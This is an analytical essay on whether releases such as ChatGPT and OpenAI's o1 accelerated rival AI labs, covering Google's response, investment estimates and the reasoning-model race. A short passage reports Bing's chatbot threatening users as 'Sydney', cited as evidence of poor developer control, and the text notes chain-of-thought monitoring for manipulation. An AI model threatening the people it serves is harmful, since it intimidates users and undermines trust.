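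Parfit changed his mind about overdetermination. In an earlier book, he imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him, and said that each acted wrongly because together they harmed him. By 1988 he thought there was no need to appeal to what people do together. He argued that neither man had made things worse for him, so neither had harmed him in the sense that matters morally. But if each meant to kill him and did not know about the other, each was to blame for attempting murder.

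Parfit also compared cases like this to standing in a flat valley, where people can reach higher ground only by moving together. A and B are in this position because C hurries if only one of them holds back, but keeps to its schedule if both do. Parfit argued that when trying requires no sacrifice, each should try as long as there is any chance that the other will, because it may help and cannot do harm. When holding back requires a sacrifice, such as losing customers, a lab that does it alone makes the outcome slightly worse, so each has to predict what the other will do.

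Real launches seldom coincide exactly. Suppose A launches a week before B, and C starts hurrying at once. Without A's launch, B's would have made C hurry about a week later, so the but-for gain from A's launch is about a week. Most people would still say that A caused the rush, and both judgments can be right. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, separates causal responsibility for an event from marginal contribution to it. If one person does something that will soon kill a victim, and another shoots the victim dead a few minutes before it takes effect, the shooter is causally responsible for the death even though the victim would have died minutes later anyway.

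Lewis's later theory suggests a way to tell which launch C was responding to. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Similarly, if C rushed out a product that copied A's features and had nothing in common with B's, that is evidence that A's launch caused the rush. It is not evidence that C wouldn't have rushed if B had launched alone.

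### The overhang objection

Some people accept that a release can speed up rivals for a while but doubt that much of the gain will last. In AI, an overhang is a stock of improvements that labs could make quickly but have not made yet, for example because nobody has tried hard to get the most out of existing models. A rival that hurries uses up part of this stock, so its later progress is slower than it would otherwise have been.

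In a 2023 debate among AI safety researchers, one defender of this view suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring the most important later milestones forward by only half a year. Increasing investment and computing power, training new researchers and building products all take time, and a burst of progress in AI only partly speeds these up. In the formula, the gain is twelve months at nearby levels of capability and six at distant ones. If the rival in the table lost half its gain after the first launch, it would launch in months 9, 22½ and 34½.

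The defender added that a month shortly before dangerous systems arrive is worth more than a month now, because researchers will have better models to study and governments will be more attentive. If later time is worth twice as much, losing a year now and getting back half a year later breaks even. But the defender still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably doing more harm than good, though less harm than a simple count of months would suggest.

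Critics replied that small gains grow. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and the money compounds at 20% a year, it will be worth over $12 billion in ten years. The gain does get larger, but this does not show that the time gained also grows. Suppose capability doubles every year and a release adds a one-time 10%. The extra capability grows every year, but every later milestone arrives about seven weeks sooner. Under steady exponential growth, the release therefore causes a lasting shift of constant size. For the time gained to keep increasing, the release would have to raise the growth rate itself.

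A second reply was that using up an overhang also makes new progress possible. The critics' example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. They said that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, knew about the technique for a few years before it became common knowledge, and that labs then began training models to use it. One opponent answered that the technique spread at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so keeping it quiet had delayed almost nothing. Preliminary, unpublished work at the research group AI Impacts on past advances in AI and other technologies also gave the objection little support, finding no sign that a large advance led to slower progress afterwards.

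The objection is strongest when somebody would almost certainly have made the same improvements soon, and when making them early attracts no extra money and produces no new ideas. A quiet improvement inside one lab might come close to meeting both conditions. A launch that frightens competitors is much less likely to meet the second, because they may respond by raising more money, hiring more people and buying more chips.

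## What did ChatGPT set off at Google and other companies?

ChatGPT alarmed Google within weeks, although its underlying model was hardly more capable than existing ones. OpenAI (2022) released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", a web page where anyone could ask questions and follow-up questions. OpenAI made it by further training a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its initial training early that year. It called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, which developers could already use, and trained the two by nearly the same method. People ranked sample answers, and OpenAI rewarded the model for the kind they preferred. The main change was that OpenAI added training conversations written by trainers who played both the user and the assistant.

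VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another model trained with human feedback, at about the same time as ChatGPT. A programmer could therefore have built something like ChatGPT without waiting for its release. Google's London lab, DeepMind, had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could look up current information on the internet. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided not to release Sparrow for security reasons, while Google was offering its own chatbot, LaMDA, in a test environment.

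Under a capability-based definition, ChatGPT was at most a small advance. The big change was that anybody could use it for free without writing a program. It had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months, according to *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023).

### The alarm at Google

In December 2022, Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had more to lose than most companies because advertising brought in over 80% of its revenue, and people click on fewer ads if a chatbot answers their question. It could therefore see ChatGPT as a threat even though it had comparable technology.

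Grant and Metz relied on a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper had obtained, which are better evidence than an unnamed person's recollection. According to these, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release new AI prototypes and products until a company conference expected in May. Moving staff disrupts their other work, so this was more than a show of concern. We can't tell from this whether Google trained better models any sooner, or whether the Trust and Safety staff spent the time building products or checking them.

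The recording also gave some idea of Google's release plans. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that Google planned to sell LaMDA to other companies as a cloud service. Prototypes might be limited to 500,000 users and carry a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements. One executive said smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. In public, Google still sounded cautious. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, quoted senior vice president James Manyika on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

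According to a second *New York Times* report, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2023, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held several meetings with executives in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation. The two, who had left their daily roles in 2019, approved product plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into the search engine. The newspaper's sources for the meetings were two unnamed people who were not allowed to discuss them.

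The rest of that report drew largely on a slide presentation. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The slides suggest that some of this work began before ChatGPT's launch. Less than two weeks after the launch, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met and reviewed products due in May, including an image generator and the third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. Google is unlikely to have started on a third version in that time. For products like these, the code red probably meant more staff and a firmer deadline for existing work.

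In the same week as the report, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, partly to match roles to its highest priorities. Other technology companies were also cutting costs, but *Big tech is making big AI promises in earnings calls* (Bove, 2023) found them reluctant to cut back on AI. At first, Google responded to ChatGPT mainly by moving people and attention from other work.

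### Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The week before, Pichai had told investors that Google would release its latest AI to the public "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). In the announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Google had been working on the service and that LaMDA powered it. Selected testers could use Bard first, and Google opened it to the public on 21 March.

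Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so the model was not a response to it. LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. Bard ran on a smaller version that needed much less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival*. Bard was therefore largely an existing system with a new name and a public web page. The remaining question is whether ChatGPT led Google to release it earlier.

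Circumstantial evidence suggests that ChatGPT hurried Google's launch of Bard. In ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, Rory Bathgate wrote that reports had pointed to a launch in May, though he acknowledged that nobody outside Google knew the original schedule. He also quoted Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was "really ready for a product yet". In one of Google's own demonstrations, Bard gave false information about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's shares fell 7%. The error fits a hurried launch but does not prove one, since chatbots of the time often made things up, including ChatGPT, as OpenAI had warned.

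In October 2025, at an event held by the software company Salesforce, Pichai came closest to describing what Google would have done without ChatGPT. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many issues and that releasing it when OpenAI released ChatGPT would have been risky.

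His remark suggests that ChatGPT led Google to release Bard earlier, but it is unclear by how much. If he meant "a few months" after ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly when Google did open Bard to the public, so the release moved up little or not at all. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, the release moved up by that much. Either way, he was talking about when Google would release a system it had already built, so his remark is not evidence that Google developed anything faster. He was also speaking three years later, about a decision that many people regarded as a missed opportunity.

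### Changes to release reviews

Google also changed how it reviewed AI products before release. According to the slides behind the January report, it set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and pushed the employees who checked its technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. It planned to let AI teams conduct some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

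Google lowered its standard more for some products than for others. For the search engine demonstration, the slides listed getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation as priorities. For other products, Google set a lower bar and planned to curb problems such as hate and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words, without preventing them entirely.

Google's plans to approve products faster are the best evidence from this period for the fear that a race shortens safety work. They come from the company's own presentation, made within two months of ChatGPT's release. But they are only plans, and they don't show which checks Google dropped or whether a product reached the public with a fault that the old process would have caught. Faster approval also isn't evidence of faster development, because it applies to products that are already finished.

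### The merger and Gemini

Google's later changes were more likely to affect AI development itself. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called this Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind and now led the merged group, argued in the statement from Google DeepMind (2023) that building more capable AI required "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. *Google DeepMind*, the company's own account by Pichai and Hassabis, also stressed continuity, describing Google as an "AI-first" company since 2016.

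The merger put people who had been building separate language models to work on a shared family, Gemini. Listing what Google did after ChatGPT, Pichai said that it "kickstarted Gemini", brought the two labs together and had been improving its models rapidly since. A year after the merger, Google's *Building for our AI future* credited it with helping to accelerate the Gemini models. Brin took part too. PYMNTS's *Concerns Around AI Competition Bring Co-Founder Brin Back to Google* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that he had gone back to work at the company, a larger commitment than a few meetings about strategy.

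Google launched Gemini in December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT. It came in three sizes, which Google planned to add to Android phones, its search engine and its Chrome browser, GZERO Media reported. Of all Google's responses, Gemini is the most plausible example of a new project, though Google would surely have built some successor to LaMDA without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have affected whether the two labs built it together, how much computing power they had and how soon they finished, but Google has published no schedule from before ChatGPT to compare with the actual one. The executives who said the merger sped up Gemini were defending their own reorganisation.

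Whatever its origin, the programme lasted. In December 2025, Goldman (2025) reported that Altman was now the one sounding an alarm, over Gemini 3.

### Microsoft, Meta and the start-ups

The press soon called this activity an AI "arms race", and The Week's *2023* dated its start to ChatGPT's success. The label fits Google better than some of the other companies, which had different reasons for launching products in early 2023.

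OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers. In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and in February it announced that it was building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. ITPro reported that rumours of large-scale funding talks had been circulating since November. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the talks probably began before anyone knew how popular it would be, though its success may well have affected the terms. Before ChatGPT there was much less reason to expect that people would want to chat with a search engine. The new Bing looks like a new product made from a partner's existing model. It also gave Google a second rival, with far more money than OpenAI.

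Bing soon became notorious for threatening users under the name Sydney. Amodei told Patel later in 2023 that it was the best example he had seen of how poorly developers could control their models. We cannot tell from Bing's behaviour alone whether haste was to blame, and Amodei said he did not know how Microsoft had trained the model.

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Halpern lists it among the products that came out shortly after ChatGPT, but this shows only the order of events. A company needs months to collect data, choose a design and train a large model, so Meta must have started some of the work before it could have seen how the public would take to ChatGPT. Halpern's list does not show whether ChatGPT led Meta to finish or release LLaMA sooner.

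Several smaller companies were already selling, or preparing to sell, similar products. By January 2023 You.com and Perplexity offered search engines that answered questions through a chatbot, and two other start-ups, Neeva and Vectara, were improving search with related technology. In its December report, ITPro cited figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that venture capital investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, had grown 425% since 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2022. ChatGPT came out when 2022 was almost over, so it can't have caused the growth before then.

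Like Google with Bard, Anthropic released a system it already had when it launched Claude in March 2023. But Anthropic had been waiting for public models to catch up, and ChatGPT had helped to close the gap. OpenAI's launch may therefore have removed a reason to wait, which is a different effect from making a company fear losing customers.

### Chinese companies

Amodei described ChatGPT as a "starting gun" for Chinese developers. He thought Chinese companies had until then concentrated on commercial products and paid less attention to basic research on scaling, which studies how models improve with more data and computing power. Patel pointed out that the Chinese search company Baidu had a group working on scaling many years earlier. Amodei, who once worked at Baidu, replied that the group had grown out of an American lab somewhat disconnected from the rest of the company. By the summer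 of 2023, he said, Chinese developers were trying "very aggressively to catch up", though the US remained substantially ahead.

If Amodei was right, ChatGPT brought in developers who had not been competing seriously at the frontier, an effect that Google's case does not show. That would matter more in the long run than an early launch by a company that was already competing. But Amodei was the head of an American competitor, he mentioned no particular Chinese company's plans, and he said he had never been to China. His remark is an informed observer's impression, and testing it would require knowing what Baidu and other Chinese firms were already working on in November 2022.

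## How much did ChatGPT speed up AI development?

Several people have tried to estimate how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their answers range from one week to about four months, and guesses about a world without OpenAI or Anthropic range from months to years. Most of these people were commenting on blog posts in 2023, were already worried about AI risk, and had no access to the companies' plans, so their reasoning is more useful than their numbers.

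### Ten billion dollars, or one to four weeks

The most detailed discussion began as an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method of rewarding preferred answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Critics said RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more useful and profitable. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the development of the method, which Paul Christiano had worked on at OpenAI until the start of 2021.

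One critic said that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Something else, probably GPT-4, would have shown them before long, so he preferred to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long. He also argued that anyone who credits ChatGPT with $10 billion should also credit GPT-3, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, and much else. Those credits would soon add up to more than the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

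The critic then explained the figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at roughly $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google spend internally. The critic thought this might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. That made $50–125 billion due to products, and ChatGPT, by far the most successful AI product yet, needed to be responsible for only 8–20% of that to reach the figure.

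Christiano had not realised that the critic defined investment so broadly. Given that definition, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised the total by $10 billion, or 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection, because the variances of independent influences add up, but the sizes of their effects do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion, since \(100 \times 10^2 = 100^2\).

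They still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment might take one or two weeks off the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the increase lasted only a year, he guessed less than one week. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks.

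The two also disagreed about how easily another company could have matched ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought the free chat page mattered more than RLHF, and that OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model on examples of good dialogue. The critic thought RLHF was essential for keeping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its maker, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users, as evidence. This relied on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. If Christiano was right, a rival could have done what OpenAI did within months, and ChatGPT's effect was correspondingly small.

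### From 2–5% more money to one or two weeks

Christiano did not show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple model gives almost the same answer. Suppose that AI reaches a given level of capability when labs have enough effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute multiplies by \(g\) every year, and a launch permanently raises it by a fraction \(x\), each later milestone arrives earlier by

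\[
\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g} \text{ years.}
\]

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman as saying that effective compute grows fourfold or more each year. If we use \(g = 4\), an increase of 2% brings milestones forward by about 0.7 weeks and an increase of 5% by about 1.8 weeks. Because inputs grow this fast, even if ChatGPT had doubled the field's effective compute, it would have brought milestones forward by only six months.

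The model assumes that the extra investment lasts, that 1% more money buys 1% more effective compute, and that the launch does not change the growth rate. It also takes no account of where the money goes. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer by a large factor:

- **Slower growth.** If effective compute only doubles each year, the gain is 1.5 to 3.7 weeks.
- **Shortages.** Labs may not be able to buy enough chips or hire enough experienced researchers. If 1% more money buys only half a percent more effective compute, the gain halves.
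- **A single good year.** Suppose that progress depends on everything labs have spent so far, that this total quadruples each year, and that spending is 5% higher for one year only. The gain is about ten days at the end of that year and two and a half days a year later, because later spending swamps it.
- **No growth at all.** If spending is flat and a milestone is ten years away, a lasting increase of 2–5% saves between ten and twenty-five weeks. Progress is then proportional to money, and the saving grows with the distance to the milestone.
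- **Faster growth.** If the launch raises annual growth from 3.8-fold to fourfold, a milestone ten years away arrives more than four months sooner.

The last case matters most for judging ChatGPT. Its success may have brought in more money, which paid for better models, which brought in still more. Christiano acknowledged that his figure depended on how much of the growth in investment came from this feedback and how much would have happened anyway.

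The estimate also depends on total AI investment. Another commenter thought $200–500 billion was much too high, because a technology company investing $50 billion would need some 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, for which the formula gives about seven weeks. The narrower total may be better here, since spending on chip start-ups and self-driving cars does little to bring AGI closer.

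The critic reached 8–16 weeks by a similar route. The critic expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that it would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI's arrival. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The critic added the rest for the chance that extra investment would attract still more, and for a small probability that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. In the formula, 8–16 weeks requires a lasting increase in effective compute of roughly 24–53%, so the estimate depends heavily on these further effects.

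Christiano also estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models, in a footnote he added long after publishing the post. He guessed that it had put him among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but the simple model also gives a low estimate for anything that adds only a few tenths of a percent to the field's progress.

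### Would an early product mean early transformative AI?

Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, considered whether a successful and careful AI lab could make the world safer. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. A commenter objected that a lab at the frontier makes its rivals hurry, and estimated that Anthropic's existence sped up AI development by three to five months.

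The commenter's argument was mainly about release dates. Google had not been a serious competitor in the previous seven months, so only Anthropic's public products came close to OpenAI's. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept offering ChatGPT as it was for longer, and then GPT-4 without plugins or a tool for running code. The commenter thought OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic, and that the two features would not otherwise have existed.

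This is hard to believe about ChatGPT. Anthropic had no public product in November 2022, so OpenAI would have had to be reacting to what it knew or feared about an unreleased model. That is possible, but the commenter offered no evidence for it. The estimate also assumes that releasing a product some months earlier speeds up development by as many months, which Karnofsky called "a big leap". He thought it fairly clear from the history of other technologies that releasing a particular product a few months earlier or later would have changed the dates of later breakthroughs by much less.

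The commenter replied that the effects of an early product release compound, so a three-month head start on a product would bring forward transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by more than three months. On this view, the early release brings forward investment, demand for chips and new talent, and better AI then helps to build the next generation of AI.

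Karnofsky considered what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. OpenAI would still have had the underlying technology, and he thought we should assume it would have released GPT-4 on the same day it actually did. Research would have continued in the meantime. He expected the companies already working on language models to matter far more than newcomers, and those companies had enough money to work at nearly full speed during the few months between the two releases.

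How much ChatGPT sped up AI development depends on what investors respond to. If they respond to hype, and need time to move money and people, a later ChatGPT would have delayed everything that followed. If they respond to how good the best visible systems are, GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much in March 2023 even if ChatGPT had come later, so ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered. Karnofsky thought the truth lay somewhere in between. He also noted that image generators such as Midjourney were attracting investment at the same time, and that a later ChatGPT would have delayed attention from policymakers, and that attention might have slowed development.

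OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have alerted everyone to AI's progress by itself, and its release date didn't depend on ChatGPT, then ChatGPT alerted them at most fifteen weeks earlier. Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT sped up AGI by one to four weeks then implies that about 7% to 27% of that head start carries through to AGI, while the critic's estimate of 8–16 weeks implies that at least half of it does. An estimate above fifteen weeks needs an extra assumption, for example that ChatGPT's popularity made OpenAI finish GPT-4 sooner or that its effects compound.

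Karnofsky didn't see why the effects of ChatGPT's launch should compound. Even without ChatGPT, investors would have seen impressive products, companies would have bought more chips and talented people would have entered the field at some point before transformative AI. If all of these happen three months sooner, transformative AI should arrive at most three months sooner. This is a good argument unless the launch permanently raises the growth rate of investment.

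### A world without OpenAI

In a separate 2023 discussion of whether people blamed OpenAI too harshly, one commenter guessed that Google and others had been only about six months from their own releases. That roughly fits Pichai's later remark, reported by NDTV, that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway.

Six months is a guess about when the public would otherwise have had a product like ChatGPT, not about when AGI will arrive. Google's launch also might not have had the same effect. The commenter thought people might have got used to AI gradually and never felt alarmed if ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 had not come out in quick succession.

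A participant in the same discussion guessed that without OpenAI, a model like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later, because few organisations could have bet on RLHF and on scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3, and even fewer would have. The participant had eyeballed this figure and asked for better estimates. The upper end looks doubtful, since Google had already built LaMDA and PaLM, which the participant thought was probably once the most powerful language model in the world. But Google built them partly in a world that OpenAI had already influenced, so they don't settle the question.

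The participant also described two extreme cases. If progress depends only on the price of computing power, OpenAI brought the intermediate products forward without changing when AGI arrives. If it depends only on new ideas, OpenAI brought AGI forward by trying some of the necessary ideas early. The participant thought reality was closer to the second case. Someone replying accepted that case for the sake of argument but questioned how harmful the acceleration was. They doubted that the lost years would have been useful, because safety researchers had learned from language models that some of their earlier assumptions were wrong.

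### Why the estimates differ so much

The participants mostly agreed that ChatGPT was extraordinarily popular, that Google and Microsoft reacted to it, and that large language models existed before it. Part of their disagreement is only apparent, because their estimates use different counterfactuals and measure different delays.

| Source of the guess | Removed from history | What arrives later | Delay |
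|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's critic | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| Karnofsky's critic | Anthropic | transformative AI | 3–5 months |
| Commenter on Google | OpenAI's public releases | similar products from Google and others | about 6 months |
| Critic of OpenAI | OpenAI | a model like ChatGPT | 3–7 years |

Only the first two rows are estimates of the same quantity, and their midpoints differ by a factor of about five. Christiano attributed the gap to a lasting difference in outlook. He tends to think underlying conditions, such as better chips and known techniques, determine when a technology arrives, while his critic gives more weight to chance and individual decisions.

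Claims about later launches have the same problem. In a 2024 discussion of Claude 3, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's release would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. Even if the guess was right, Karnofsky's objection applies, and AGI might arrive only days or weeks sooner.

Companies' internal records could settle some of these points. OpenAI's schedule for GPT-4 before and after ChatGPT's launch would show whether it is reasonable to assume that GPT-4 would have come out on the same date without ChatGPT. If Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their AI budgets sharply in the winter of 2022–23 and barely changed them after GPT-4, investment followed hype more than visible capability. Chip orders would show how quickly companies turned the money into computing power, and whether they placed new orders or brought old ones forward. Hiring records would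 show whether companies recruited new people or moved staff from other AI work, which bears on the critic's multiplier of three to five.

These records wouldn't show how much sooner AGI would arrive because of a month gained in 2023. Estimating that would still require a forecasting model, and two people with the same budget data could choose different ones. The records would narrow the range of estimates for rivals' next few AI models much more than the range for AGI.

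### Does a launch matter less once a race has begun?

Karnofsky told his critic that the change in the situation mattered more than any of these points. In mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about having a careful lab at the frontier, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and he thought another lab's products would add much less acceleration. He later thought the harm had fallen further, although he remained ambivalent.

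His reasoning resembles Amodei's defence of Anthropic, but he explains more fully why the effect should shrink. Executives and investors learned something new from the first popular chatbot but learn little from the fifth, and companies that already have ample money and are working at nearly full speed cannot go much faster in response. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, by which time he worked at Anthropic, Karnofsky argued that rivals would welcome an announcement that Anthropic was slowing down, because it would improve their chances of winning. If so, Anthropic's products were no longer what drove their work.

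The argument fits Claude 3 better than it fits early 2023. Google merged its two main AI groups almost five months after ChatGPT came out, partly to move faster, so it had not yet reached full speed in early 2023. A launch then could still add pressure, even though the race had started. If time matters more close to dangerous systems, a launch that brings them a week closer in 2026 could do as much damage as one that brought them a month closer in 2023.

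Every lab except the first can use the same excuse, and each may be right that its own contribution is small, even though their releases together keep the race going. The excuse is weaker for a lab that shows rivals something they did not know. Companies already spending as much as they can may still redirect that spending when a competitor reveals a better way to improve models.

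## What did the first reasoning models set off?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model from a leading lab that the public could use. Within six months DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, xAI and Anthropic had released reasoning models. With o1, OpenAI showed its rivals a better way to train models, whereas from ChatGPT they had learned how much people wanted a kind of product that Google, at least, could already build.

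### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. In training, o1 learned to break a problem into steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed.

The gains were largest in mathematics. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best non-reasoning model, solved 12% of the problems on average on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000. On the GPQA science questions, o1 became the first model to beat the PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited for comparison.

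These were the scores of o1, which OpenAI did not release until December. The public got o1-preview, an earlier version that solved 45% of the AIME problems in one attempt. Rivals therefore learned in September about a better model than the one they could try. Our estimate of how quickly they caught up depends on which of the two models we start from.

OpenAI also published two graphs that may have mattered more to other labs than any single score. One showed accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising smoothly with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. A research director at another lab could conclude that the method worked and that more computing power would keep improving the results.

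OpenAI said much less about how it had done this, and did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored answers. It also hid the model's raw chains of thought, apart from a few examples, and showed ChatGPT users only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience and "competitive advantage". It also wanted to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving them unpolished and therefore unfit to show. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning.

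### Proof, pressure and disclosure

A release can speed up rivals in three ways. It can prove that an approach works, so they can stop dividing their researchers among several uncertain ideas. It can make them afraid of losing business, as Google was after ChatGPT. Its maker can also disclose the method, which saves them the time of working it out.

Proof, pressure and disclosure should leave different evidence. If proof was the cause, labs with few customers to lose should also have moved researchers and computing power to the new method. Pressure should lead labs to release products quickly, even when they are hardly better than the old ones. Disclosure should lead to models that copy specific details of the method, and should help the weaker research groups most.

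OpenAI's announcement gave strong evidence of what o1-preview could do but few details of how it worked. It is less clear how much pressure the release put on competitors. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks, so most people who used a chatbot for emails had no reason to switch.

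The table shows when the followers appeared and their ECI scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. For comparison, o1-preview scores 135.8 and the full o1 scores 142.7.

| Model | Lab | First public release | Weeks after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 | no score |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | late November 2024 | 11 | no score |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 | 136.2 (January version) |
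| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 23 | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 | 141.8 |

Epoch AI gives Grok 3 a later release date, 9 April 2025, apparently because that is when developers could first build on it. By that date, Grok 3 came 30 weeks after o1-preview instead of 23.

### What DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek published by far the fullest account of its work, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and gave it problems whose answers a computer program could check. For each problem they sampled a group of answers and gave each answer \(i\) a reward \(r_i\), mostly for being correct. They then calculated its advantage over the rest of the group,

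\[
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},
\]

and adjusted the model to make answers with a high advantage more likely. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. DeepSeek calls this method GRPO. It is cheaper than the usual approach, which trains a second model of about the same size to predict how good each answer will turn out to be.

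DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked examples. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps without being programmed to. This model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some example reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1.

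DeepSeek already had its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Its researchers had introduced GRPO more than half a year earlier, in an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and had published related work on reinforcement learning in 2023. But Guo and colleagues wrote that these earlier projects depended heavily on supervised data, examples prepared in advance that took a lot of time to gather. R1-Zero was new in how far it got with a checkable reward and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

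OpenAI had shown in September that this direction was promising. Guo and colleagues credited its o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. They wrote that other researchers had tried rewarding individual steps, using reinforcement learning and searching through many possible answers, but that none of these methods had matched o1's general reasoning. They also called making good use of extra thinking time an open question, which suggests that they had not learned how to do it from OpenAI's announcement. They measured their own progress against successive versions of o1.

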